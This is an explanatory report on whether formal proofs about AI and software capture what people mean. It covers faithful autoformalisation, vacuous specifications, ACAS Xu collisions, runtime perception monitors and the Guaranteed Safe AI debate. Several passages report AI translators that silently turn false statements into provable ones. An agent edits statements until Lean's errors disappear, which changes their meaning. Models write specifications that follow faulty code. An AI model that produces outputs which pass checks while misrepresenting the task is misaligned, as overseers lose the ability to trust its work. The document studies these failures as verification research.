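A theorem can be true without capturing what people meant, because the rule leaves out a case, has premises that nothing can meet, or states a substitute for what people want. These mistakes matter more now that AI models write many of the rules by translating ordinary language into a formal language. Researchers call this autoformalisation, and they call a translation faithful if it means the same as the original.

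### Rules that leave out a case

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that swaps the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A", and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a formal rule for this program, and a verifier confirmed that the program obeys it. But the rule requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" would pass too. The rule also excludes inputs such as "+", which the real program handles correctly, so the proof doesn't cover them.

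*VERINA* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the answer had to be a number without leading zeros. The language model's rule checked only that the answer contained at least one digit and that all the digits were valid, so "007" would have passed.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors language models made when translating written requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, behavior that violated the requirement could still satisfy the formula.

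Such errors are also hard to notice. Somebody usually complains when a rule is too strict, because it blocks correct behaviour, but a rule that is too weak causes no trouble until the system does something the rule should have prevented.

### Premises that nothing can meet

A statement of the form "if P, then Q" is false only if P can be true while Q is false. If P can never be true, the statement is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it vacuous.

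Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) show in *FaithformBench* how a translation can turn a false claim into a vacuous truth. They began with a correct step of reasoning: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. They changed 45 to 51, which makes the step false, and gave the altered step to Kimina, an AI model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so 3ˣ could be 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, but never 5. Because the premise is impossible, Lean accepts a proof that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and would accept a proof that it equals any other number.

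The step is false only if x can be a non-integer, since 3ˣ = 5 when x is about 1.465. For the original step with 45, Kimina had correctly declared x to be a real number. Cornish and colleagues call it silent correction when the translator turns a false statement into a true one without flagging the change.

A mix-up of units can make a company's formal rule vacuous. Suppose a trading firm requires a manager's approval for any order of more than 10% of its capital. The translator writes the condition as "share > 10", but the firm's software stores 10% as 0.1, so the rule applies only to orders worth more than ten times the firm's capital. If the firm never places orders larger than its capital, a verifier can easily prove that every order complies, and no manager has to approve any of them.

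A rule is equally empty if its conclusion can't fail. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a theorem about functions that reach a highest value. In the correct version, some point is at least as high as every other point. If the translator swaps the order of "some" and "every", the statement becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high". That is always true, because every point is as high as itself. Lean accepts both versions, and a proof of the second gives no information about the intended theorem.

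### Robustness as a substitute for correctness

People want a classifier to give the right label, but nobody can define the right label in terms of pixels, so researchers prove local robustness as a substitute.

A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Suppose it always gives the label "80" a score of 5 and every other label a score of 0. Its scores never change, so its Lipschitz constant L is 0. The margin check from the section on certificates requires the margin to exceed L × ε. Here the margin is 5 and L × ε is 0 for any distance ε, so every image, including images of 30 signs, stop signs and cats, receives a certificate for every distance. A developer who chose between networks only by the share of certified images would choose this one.

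When all the images within a small distance show the same sign, robustness is necessary for the network to label them all correctly, but not sufficient. Correct labels would all be the same, so a counterexample to robustness proves that the network gets at least one of these images wrong. A proof of robustness shows only that the network is right about all of them or wrong about all of them.

Certified labels are still more likely to be correct. In Murray's tests on small photographs, with rounding taken into account, the network correctly labelled 57.7% of all images and about 90% of those that received a certificate. A system that acted only on certified labels would make far fewer mistakes on such images, but about one in ten of the labels certified as stable would be wrong. Developers can measure this on test images because they know the right labels, but nobody knows the right labels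 for new images when the system is running.

At larger distances, the substitute can conflict with the goal. A few strokes turn the 3 on a speed sign into an 8. If the chosen distance is large enough to include that change, a robust network has to give both signs the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

### How often AI models mistranslate

To measure silent correction, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that experts had marked as error-free. They had a language model change each step slightly to make it false. Three other models judged that the change had worked for 97.8% of the steps. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator has silently corrected it.

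Four of the systems were small models trained specifically for translation, and all four often corrected false steps. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect the corrections are a side effect of training these models to produce statements that Lean can prove. The other four systems, large general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often.

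The test can reveal unfaithful translations but can't show that a translator is faithful. A system that translated every true step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score. The prover also fails to settle some statements, and the test doesn't count those as errors.

A translation that Lean accepts as well formed may still be wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers checked the 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected, and confirmed errors in 54. Tolmach and Klaus give the agent's two acceptance rates as 89.5% and 60.5%, probably from an earlier version of the paper.

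Letting GPT-5.2 read Lean's error messages and try again nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it also increased the number of well-formed, unfaithful ones eightfold. Without any tools, the model produced 54 well-formed translations, and the judges rejected 9 of them. With the error messages, it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. An agent that keeps editing a statement until the error messages disappear can change what the statement means.

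Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements. GPT-5.2, as the judge, accepted translations for 83.3% of the statements from each model. Two AI reviewers, one of them Opus 5.5, then examined the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as translation errors. Most of the other rejections seem to have been the judge's mistakes. The true error rates are unknown because nobody reviewed the accepted translations. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

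Specifications for programs are a harder test, because a rule has to cover every input. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing formal specifications for 581 problems from a programming contest, using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. The three open models succeeded on 21.5% to 25.5%. The faulty specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

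Writing the formal rule, or specification, was sometimes harder for GPT-5.3 Codex than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which the model had written a wrong specification, and it wrote a working program for 153 of them.

A model that sees the program as well as the requirement may write the program's mistakes into the specification, and a verifier can then prove that the faulty program meets it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with faulty programs. For two groups of these programs, GPT-5.4-mini wrote 38 specifications that followed the faulty code and 25 that were merely too weak.

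### When the description of the system is wrong

A formal description of a system can misrepresent the system, just as a formal rule can misrepresent what people meant. SysMoBench tests whether AI models can describe eleven real software systems in TLA+, a language for specifying programs that run in parallel or on several machines. To check a description, the benchmark records the real program as it runs, splits the recording into single steps, and tests whether the description allows each one.

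According to an article by the benchmark's developers, published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on agreement with the real program and 41% on the properties the system should have. When the developers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a widely used database, it described the textbook method Etcd is based on and included very little about Etcd itself.

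Two mistakes in Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, a program that helps a group of servers coordinate, show why a description must match the real program. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server changes its vote, ZooKeeper overwrites the old one, but the description kept both. It therefore included situations that never occur, which could cause false alarms. In the description, servers also refused messages from a newer round of voting, whereas a real server updates its own round number and then processes the message. The description therefore left out situations that occur in every election. This second mistake is more dangerous, since a proof can succeed just because the description omits the situations in which the program fails.

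Agents that can explore the program's code do better. The benchmark's developers built one called Specula, which got full scores for agreement and properties on all the current tasks. Even a full score covers only the recorded steps.

### Whether people notice a wrong rule

If AI models write the rules, people have to check them. Researchers often describe formal rules as easy for humans to interpret, but they have rarely tested this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people.

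Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory then ran an experiment with 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods. Each person saw a simple grid game in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. They also saw a formal rule that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan the rule allowed would win, whether some allowed plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rule.

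On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, where random guessing between three answers would give 33%. Showing them the rule as a formula, as English text or as a decision tree made no measurable difference, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. People approved rules too readily. When a rule allowed a losing plan, they gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better overall, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

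In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people search for losing plans. Participants in two groups had to draw three winning plans that a rule allowed before approving it, or one losing plan before rejecting it. One of the groups also received automatic feedback on whether its plans obeyed the rule. The two groups scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for people who didn't have to draw anything, a difference that could be due to chance. The scores were higher than in the first experiment, but there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have given 50%.

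Programmers have similar difficulties with rules about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a rule that a language model had written about its output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct rules but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than guessing. They were about equally confident in both cases.

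One of the paper's examples shows how easy it is to miss a mistake in a formal rule. A function has to report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The model's rule requires that, if the function answers "yes", the list must contain two different numbers that are close enough. For the list 3, 3, the rule rejects the correct answer, "yes", because the two numbers are the same. The rule also places no condition on the answer "no", so a function that always answered "no" would pass.

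Explanations in ordinary language didn't help the programmers overall. With poor explanations, they were less accurate than with good ones, and more confident than with no explanation. Systems that translate a formal rule back into ordinary language for people to check could have the same problem. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for mathematics students. It translates each step of a student's proof into Lean, then displays in ordinary language how it interpreted the step. In the 3ˣ = 5 example, a student could notice that the system had taken x to be a natural number, but only if the translation back mentioned it.

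People do better at some other tasks. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports a study in which people without training in logic successfully used a guided interface to read and write formal queries that called up videos of an AI agent's behaviour. Understanding what a query describes is easier than deciding whether a rule excludes every bad outcome, which requires people to think of cases that nobody has shown them.

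### Ways to catch a wrong rule

When a formal rule can be tested on known cases, people don't have to imagine the cases themselves. Agarwal and colleagues tested each specification on inputs and outputs it should accept and others it should reject. Their paper illustrates the method with the small task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or answering −1 if the number isn't there.

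| Test case | Right verdict | Faulty rule that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| List 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept the input | Each number must be larger than the one before |
| List 3, 2, 3 | Reject the input, which isn't sorted | The list must only have the stated length |
| Find 24 in the first list, answer −1 | Accept the answer | The answer must be a position in the list |
| Find 20 in the first list, answer 3 | Reject the answer, since 20 first appears at position 1 | The number at that position must be 20 |

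Tests of a formal rule need to include cases that the rule should reject. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote specifications that passed every test of valid cases for 76.6% of the problems, but this fell to 57.8% when the tests also included invalid cases. Many of the invalid cases came from contestants trying to break each other's programs, so these cases targeted mistakes that people make. An AI judge was a poor replacement for these tests. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of its own 191 faulty specifications when it reviewed them.

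Developers can also use such tests to train better translators. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 27 billion parameters largely in this way. The model produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 14.3% of their test problems before training and 84.3% after. But if a specification omits a case that none of the tests covers, the tests can't reveal the omission.

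A solver can search for cases where two translations of the same rule disagree. If one translator writes that an order must not exceed 10% of the firm's daily capital of $90 million, and another writes that it must be below 10%, the solver will find that they disagree about an order of exactly $9 million. The firm then only has to decide whether to allow that order, which is much easier than checking a formula. But if both translators applied the limit to each order separately, the solver would find no difference, and an agent could still spend half of the day's capital in ten orders of $4.5 million each.

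Wang and colleagues' results show that this comparison catches some mistakes but misses others. For each of 3,037 programming problems, an AI model wrote a specification in two forms, one that described a correct answer and one that a computer could run on test cases. All the specifications had passed the tests and the AI judges. When the researchers tried to prove that the two forms always agreed, they found mistakes in 31 problems and corrected them. Experts then reviewed 300 of the problems and still found errors in 21. Nine of these errors were misunderstandings that both forms shared. The model had based the second form on the first, so the two were not independent. Separate translators might share fewer misunderstandings, but different language models also tend to make similar mistakes.

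The comparison can also end without a result. Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted as faithful. An automatic search proved 113 pairs equivalent and left the other 70 unresolved.

Impossible premises are easier to find. The developer asks a solver for one situation that meets all of a rule's premises. If none exists, as with "x is a natural number and 3ˣ = 5", the rule is vacuous. The developer can also ask for a behaviour that the rule forbids. If there is none, the rule can't be broken and is equally useless. *VerusEval* (2026) points out that every program satisfies a specification with either defect, so a verifier's approval can't reveal either one.

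However, a rule can pass this check because of a single odd situation. If the trading firm could place orders with borrowed money, the solver might find an order worth eleven times the firm's capital. That order would satisfy the premise "share > 10", but the rule would still apply to almost none of the orders that need a manager's approval.

None of these automatic methods can detect that a rule states the wrong goal. The network that always answers "80" passes any test of robustness, two translations of the robustness property would agree, and the property's premises are easy to meet. A person who knows what the system is for has to point out that the label must also be right.

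Experts make mistakes too, particularly when the formal language has conventions they don't expect. One of the statements in Zhang and colleagues' study concerns sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each of their members. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematical library treats the zero matrix as their inverse. This convention made the agent's translation false. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10 for faithfulness.

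A company that writes its rules in advance has time to combine all these methods. A system that translates each new statement while a user waits, such as AWS's service for checking an agent's replies, can't ask an expert about each one. Its developers can test the translator beforehand, but at runtime only the automatic checks are fast enough, and they can't catch every mistranslation.

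## Whether the world matches the proof's assumptions

A proof about a machine relies on assumptions about the machine's surroundings. For instance, a proof that a car can stop in time no longer applies on a wet road if braking there is weaker than the proof assumes. The guarantee can then fail even if the arithmetic is exact and the formal rule is right.

### How failed assumptions limit a guarantee

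Let A stand for all the assumptions of a proof and Φ for the specification. The proof shows that Φ holds whenever A does. Any harm occurs either while A fails or while A holds, so

P(harm) = P(harm and A fails) + P(harm and A holds).

Harm together with a failure of A can't be more likely than the failure itself. And when A holds, the proof guarantees that Φ holds too. This gives

P(harm) ≤ P(A fails) + P(harm while A and Φ both hold).

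If harm occurs while the assumptions A and the formal rule Φ both hold, the rule permits something harmful. Suppose the rule never does, but an assumption fails once in 1,000 hours of driving. The bound on the risk of harm is then about 0.001 per hour, and a better proof checker hardly changes it. If bugs in the checker add a risk of one in a million per hour, removing them all lowers the bound from 0.001001 to 0.001.

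The actual risk may be much lower, because many failed assumptions do no harm. A wet road matters only when the car has to brake hard. If one failure in 100 leads to a collision, the risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour. But the one-in-100 figure has to come from tests or accident records, since the proof doesn't cover what happens once A has failed.

The risk also builds up over time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a proof that covers n steps. If its world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 per hour, this lower bound is 97.6% for a day and 84.5% for a week.

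### Aircraft that follow proved rules and still collide

The collision-avoidance networks that verifiers use as a benchmark come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that gives turning commands to an uncrewed aircraft when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best command for every situation and stored the results in a large table. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Once per second, the system picks one of these networks based on its previous command and how soon the two aircraft will be at the same altitude. The network takes the distance, directions and speeds as input and gives one of five commands: do nothing, or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

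Researchers have proved properties of these networks since 2017, when Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex. One property is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The best verifier now answers every contest query about them. But each property covers only a single command. The system is meant to prevent collisions, which depend on a series of commands and on how the aircraft responds.

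Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other at the same altitude. They made the task easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from the collisions:

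1. Divide all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings and the latest command.
2. For each group, calculate every situation one second earlier that could have led to it.
3. Round these situations to points on a grid and run the networks on each point. Keep only the points where the network gives the command that leads towards the collision.
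4. Repeat until no points are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active.

If no points are left, that group of collisions can't happen. If the search reaches the edge of the system's range, it has found a complete path from a harmless start to a collision. Because rounding changes the system slightly, Bak and Tran replayed these paths on the original networks. They usually found a real collision in less than a minute.

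In one encounter, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is slow and the two still collide. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back in. In a third, the command switches from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn a few seconds before the collision. The intruder is then almost directly behind, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, and Bak and Tran suspect that the networks handle this jump badly.

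The proofs about single commands are still correct, but they don't guarantee that the aircraft won't collide. A network that always turns when the intruder is straight ahead satisfies the property even if the turn is too late or the network gives a bad command ten seconds later.

The whole system's safety depends on the speeds that A allows. The networks are meant for aircraft flying at about 110 to 1,317 km/h. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe in 32 minutes when they assumed that the system's own aircraft flies at 1,097 km/h or more. At 1,058 km/h, the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision. Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version safe, in about a minute, with the aircraft's speed fixed at 219 km/h and the intruder's at 203 km/h. All these proofs assume that the intruder flies straight, so they don't guarantee safety if it turns towards the aircraft.

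Ordinary testing could easily have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million random encounters when the aircraft started at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters, when they started at different altitudes. Random tests also found collisions only when the system's own aircraft was flying slowly, at up to 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

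The result concerns a prototype, so it doesn't show that any system in service is unsafe. Developers could fix the problem by deploying the rounded version, which behaves like a large lookup table, so that the proof covers the system that flies. Bak and Tran expect this to make the controller only slightly worse.

### When a camera supplies the numbers

A proof about a car may assume that the nearest obstacle is 40 metres away, but that distance is an estimate by a network that interprets camera images, and it can be wrong. In the earlier stopping example, a car at 20 metres per second needs 35 metres to stop. If the network overestimates every distance by 7 metres, the car may begin its emergency stop with only 28 metres left and hit the obstacle at about 10.6 metres per second (38 km/h). Every check before the emergency stop would have passed, because the monitor used the overestimated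 distances.

Engineers can allow for such errors. If the monitor subtracts 10 metres from every reading, the proof only has to assume that the camera never overestimates a distance by more than 10 metres. But no such allowance helps if the network misses a pedestrian altogether. Proving that this never happens would require defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels and, as with road signs, nobody has such a definition. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) likewise gives the complexity of the physical environment as a reason formal methods are hard to apply to perception.

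Without a formula for what counts as a pedestrian, a specification can use a second network to classify them. Dalrymple and colleagues include specifications of this kind in their framework. A proof could then show that the car never drives towards anything the second network classifies as a person. But if that network classifies someone in a costume as a statue, the car could drive towards them even though the proof holds.

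### Monitors that watch for failed assumptions

If nobody can prove an assumption, a runtime monitor can still check for signs that it has failed. The simplest way is to compare sensors. If the camera reports a distance of 40 metres and the radar reports 33, at least one of them is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applies this idea to all the modules of a perception system and calculates an upper limit on how many faulty modules the comparisons can reveal. The limit exists because comparing modules can't reveal a fault if they are all wrong in the same way.

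Using several sensors also makes failures rarer. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, if two sensors each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail in only one case in a million. Fog can break that independence, since it affects both a camera and a laser scanner.

A single sensor's output can also be suspicious in itself. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor called FAME for a network that detects pedestrians. They wrote one rule in temporal logic, which requires that while an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, the network must detect it with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the camera frames. A program turned the rule into a monitor that needs less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

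In a driving simulator, the monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. In 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times without any internal warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures it caught, low sun blinded the camera and a nearby pedestrian vanished from the network's output for 12 frames. The monitor raised the alarm because someone it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

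In the two cases it missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule didn't cover these cases because it applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose an additional rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. Developers can check this in a simulator, where they know what every object is. A car on the road can't check it, because it relies on the network to identify objects.

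The detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 31 failures. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 79% and 99%. Yang and Wang also judged the network's failures by the same requirement that the monitor checks, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other errors, such as the network consistently and confidently overestimating distance.

Even so, a monitor like this can lower the bound. If perception fails once in 1,000 hours, the monitor catches 93.5% of the failures and the fallback always works, an undetected failure occurs about once in 15,000 hours. With 15,000 cars on the road, that would still be about one every hour.

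The fallback doesn't always work, either. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a monitor that predicts whether a car can still complete its route safely, for example without entering a restricted zone. Of 30 runs that failed, only 9 involved a missing or late warning. The paper attributes most of the other failures to the fallback controller, which couldn't always recover in dense traffic or when the car had to pass awkwardly placed checkpoints.

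Monitors also depend on assumptions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a monitor for a car's perception system, but only for the conditions the car was designed for. The paper assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves those conditions. If that monitor fails to detect snow, for example, the perception monitor may keep accepting kinds of images it was never tested on.

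### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

There is also a wider dispute about how much can be proved about the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, much as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must meet strict safety standards. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a specification and a verifier with a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.

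They consider testing alone too weak, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

The verifier may supply a full proof or a weaker guarantee, either an upper bound on the probability of harm or an estimate that gets more accurate with more computing time. World models fall into six levels, ordered by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

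| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned model of causes and effects, which people test against existing scientific models |
| 3 | Models of causes and effects that human experts have fully checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics |
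| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is the safest because it makes no assumptions about the surroundings, but few useful properties can be proved without any. For example, a gateway can guarantee that, whatever the markets do, it never forwards an order above $9 million, but not that the firm makes no loss.

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough models for the cases that matter most. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out two of them, Andrew Dickson, who published an essay in 2024, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have no complete set of symbols for the physical world. His example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in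 its landing computer, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Self-driving cars also lack proofs that they won't crash, despite large investments.

He expects AI's most serious threats to be even harder to model. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating its effect on a human body over years, and that nobody could collect the data to start such a simulation. Even with a proof about a DNA synthesis machine, a buyer would struggle to confirm that their machine matches the one in the proof. He concludes that formal methods may provide guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods, but not strong guarantees against AI's most serious threats.

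Some of the disagreement is about what the approach promises. Dickson wrote that most of its advocates expect proofs to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British research programme for the approach, replied that a specification may contain probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. But a probabilistic guarantee depends on how often the model is wrong, the ε in the earlier formula, and somebody has to estimate ε from real-world observations.

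Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model can correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The stopping-distance monitor set for a wet road relies on a cautious model of this kind, though that model would be wrong on ice. Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its developers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but not that the robot's model was sound, because nobody had certified a limit on its error.

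For viruses, Ammann suggests a test that avoids simulating a whole body. A program would compare every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that the wider defence system built on this test is too hard for current technology, and Hatfield-Dodds compares what biologists would have to learn for such models to a thousand years of progress. Dickson also notes that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, a danger that a test for viral entry doesn't address.

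Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers in a comment on Ammann's article that a DNA synthesis machine doesn't need a model of the human body. A safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. That is much easier to prove, and it resembles the rules for software agents that deny everything not explicitly allowed. But the board would then have to make the biological judgement instead of leaving it to the proof, and the machine could still make a harmful sequence if it were on the list.

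Advocates also plan to use runtime monitors and to limit how long each guarantee lasts. A system could be approved for one hour and switch to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the approval. Shorter guarantees are stronger because the model has less time to go wrong. But renewing them hourly lowers the total risk over 1,000 hours only if each renewal checks whether the assumptions still hold. Without that check, the car on the wet road would receive the same false approval every hour.

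In the comments, a critic whom others call Zac, presumably Hatfield-Dodds, objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The probability bound shows that monitoring is still useful, because the proof rules out violations of the specification only while A holds, and monitoring reduces the harm when A fails. But his objection has some force against the name "Guaranteed Safe AI", which is easy to read as a promise about the world rather than about a model of it.

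Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that complexity alone doesn't rule out their approach. They reason that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would need accurate predictions of the world, so accurate models must be possible. They add that every safety method depends on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can monitor only assumptions they know about. The argument about dangerous AI is weaker, because such a system needs a model that is accurate for one plan that works, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan that could cause harm.

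The two sides are closer on where the approach could work. Ammann thinks it suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The critic in the comments also thinks it suits well-understood, closed domains. He complains that advocates cite these domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI when arguing that guarantees are necessary.

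### What the Safeguarded AI programme had delivered by late 2026

Safeguarded AI is a large practical test of these ideas. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the £59 million programme since mid-2024, and Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in physical applications such as energy grids. The plan has since changed twice.

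In November 2025, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme dropped its plan to train its own AI systems. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead. The programme also moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity and cancelled the second phase of physical applications, although first-phase projects could finish. Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

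In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann also reports that countries have become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. There is a good precedent for this in an earlier American military research programme, where verified software withstood sustained attacks by test hackers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

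At the start of December 2026, ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reported that teams were still building and testing the programme's open-source toolkit. The page announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, with aims such as containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The most concrete result it described for a physical system came from a team working on the supply of medicines, which had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes, and was still working with companies to build and test applications. For the theory projects, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven as closed and eleven as active in September. Together, they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of formal languages for world models, specifications and certificates.

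ARIA attributes the change of course to the speed of AI progress rather than to any failure to model the physical world, so the change doesn't show that Dickson was right. But it leaves his main objection largely untested. Software is the easiest case for a world model, because a program's instructions already have a precise meaning. The cancelled phase would have tried to provide quantitative guarantees for systems whose behaviour also depends on weather, wear and people. Such systems remain a later goal in Ammann's thesis, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

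## Whether a proof explains a decision

Suppose a bank's AI model refuses someone a loan, and the bank has a valid proof that the refusal complies with its lending rules. The applicant may still have four questions:

- Why did the model choose to refuse?
- Which facts about me were enough to settle the outcome?
- Which rule, if any, allowed or blocked the decision?
- Can I understand the answer?

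A proof about a decision need not explain it. If an application is rejected, for example, a proof of local robustness would show that slightly different applications would also have failed, but not which of the applicant's figures mattered. Formal methods can identify facts that were enough to settle the outcome, and a rule engine can report the rule it applied. Finding out why a model produced its decision is much harder.

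### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is one item of the input, such as a person's income or one pixel of an image. For a model f and an input x, a set of features S is sufficient if f(x′) = f(x) for every permitted input x′ that matches x on every feature in S. S is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller subset of S is.

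Suppose, for example, that a simple model scores loan applicants on income, debt and age. It adds one point for every $1,000 of income, subtracts one for every $1,000 of debt, and adds one for every five years of age above 20. It approves a loan at 60 points or more. An applicant aged 30 who earns $40,000 and owes $60,000 scores 40 − 60 + 2 = −18, which is 78 points too low. The table shows how many points each feature could add if incomes can go up to $100,000 and ages up to 70.

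| Feature | Applicant's value | Best permitted value | Points it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $40,000 | $100,000 | 60 |
| Debt | $60,000 | $0 | 60 |
| Age | 30 | 70 | 8 |

With this income, even the best debt and age would add only 68 points, so income alone is an abductive explanation of the refusal. By the same calculation, debt alone is another, equally valid explanation. Neither includes age, so age is irrelevant to this refusal, although the model uses it and it could decide the case of someone only five points short.

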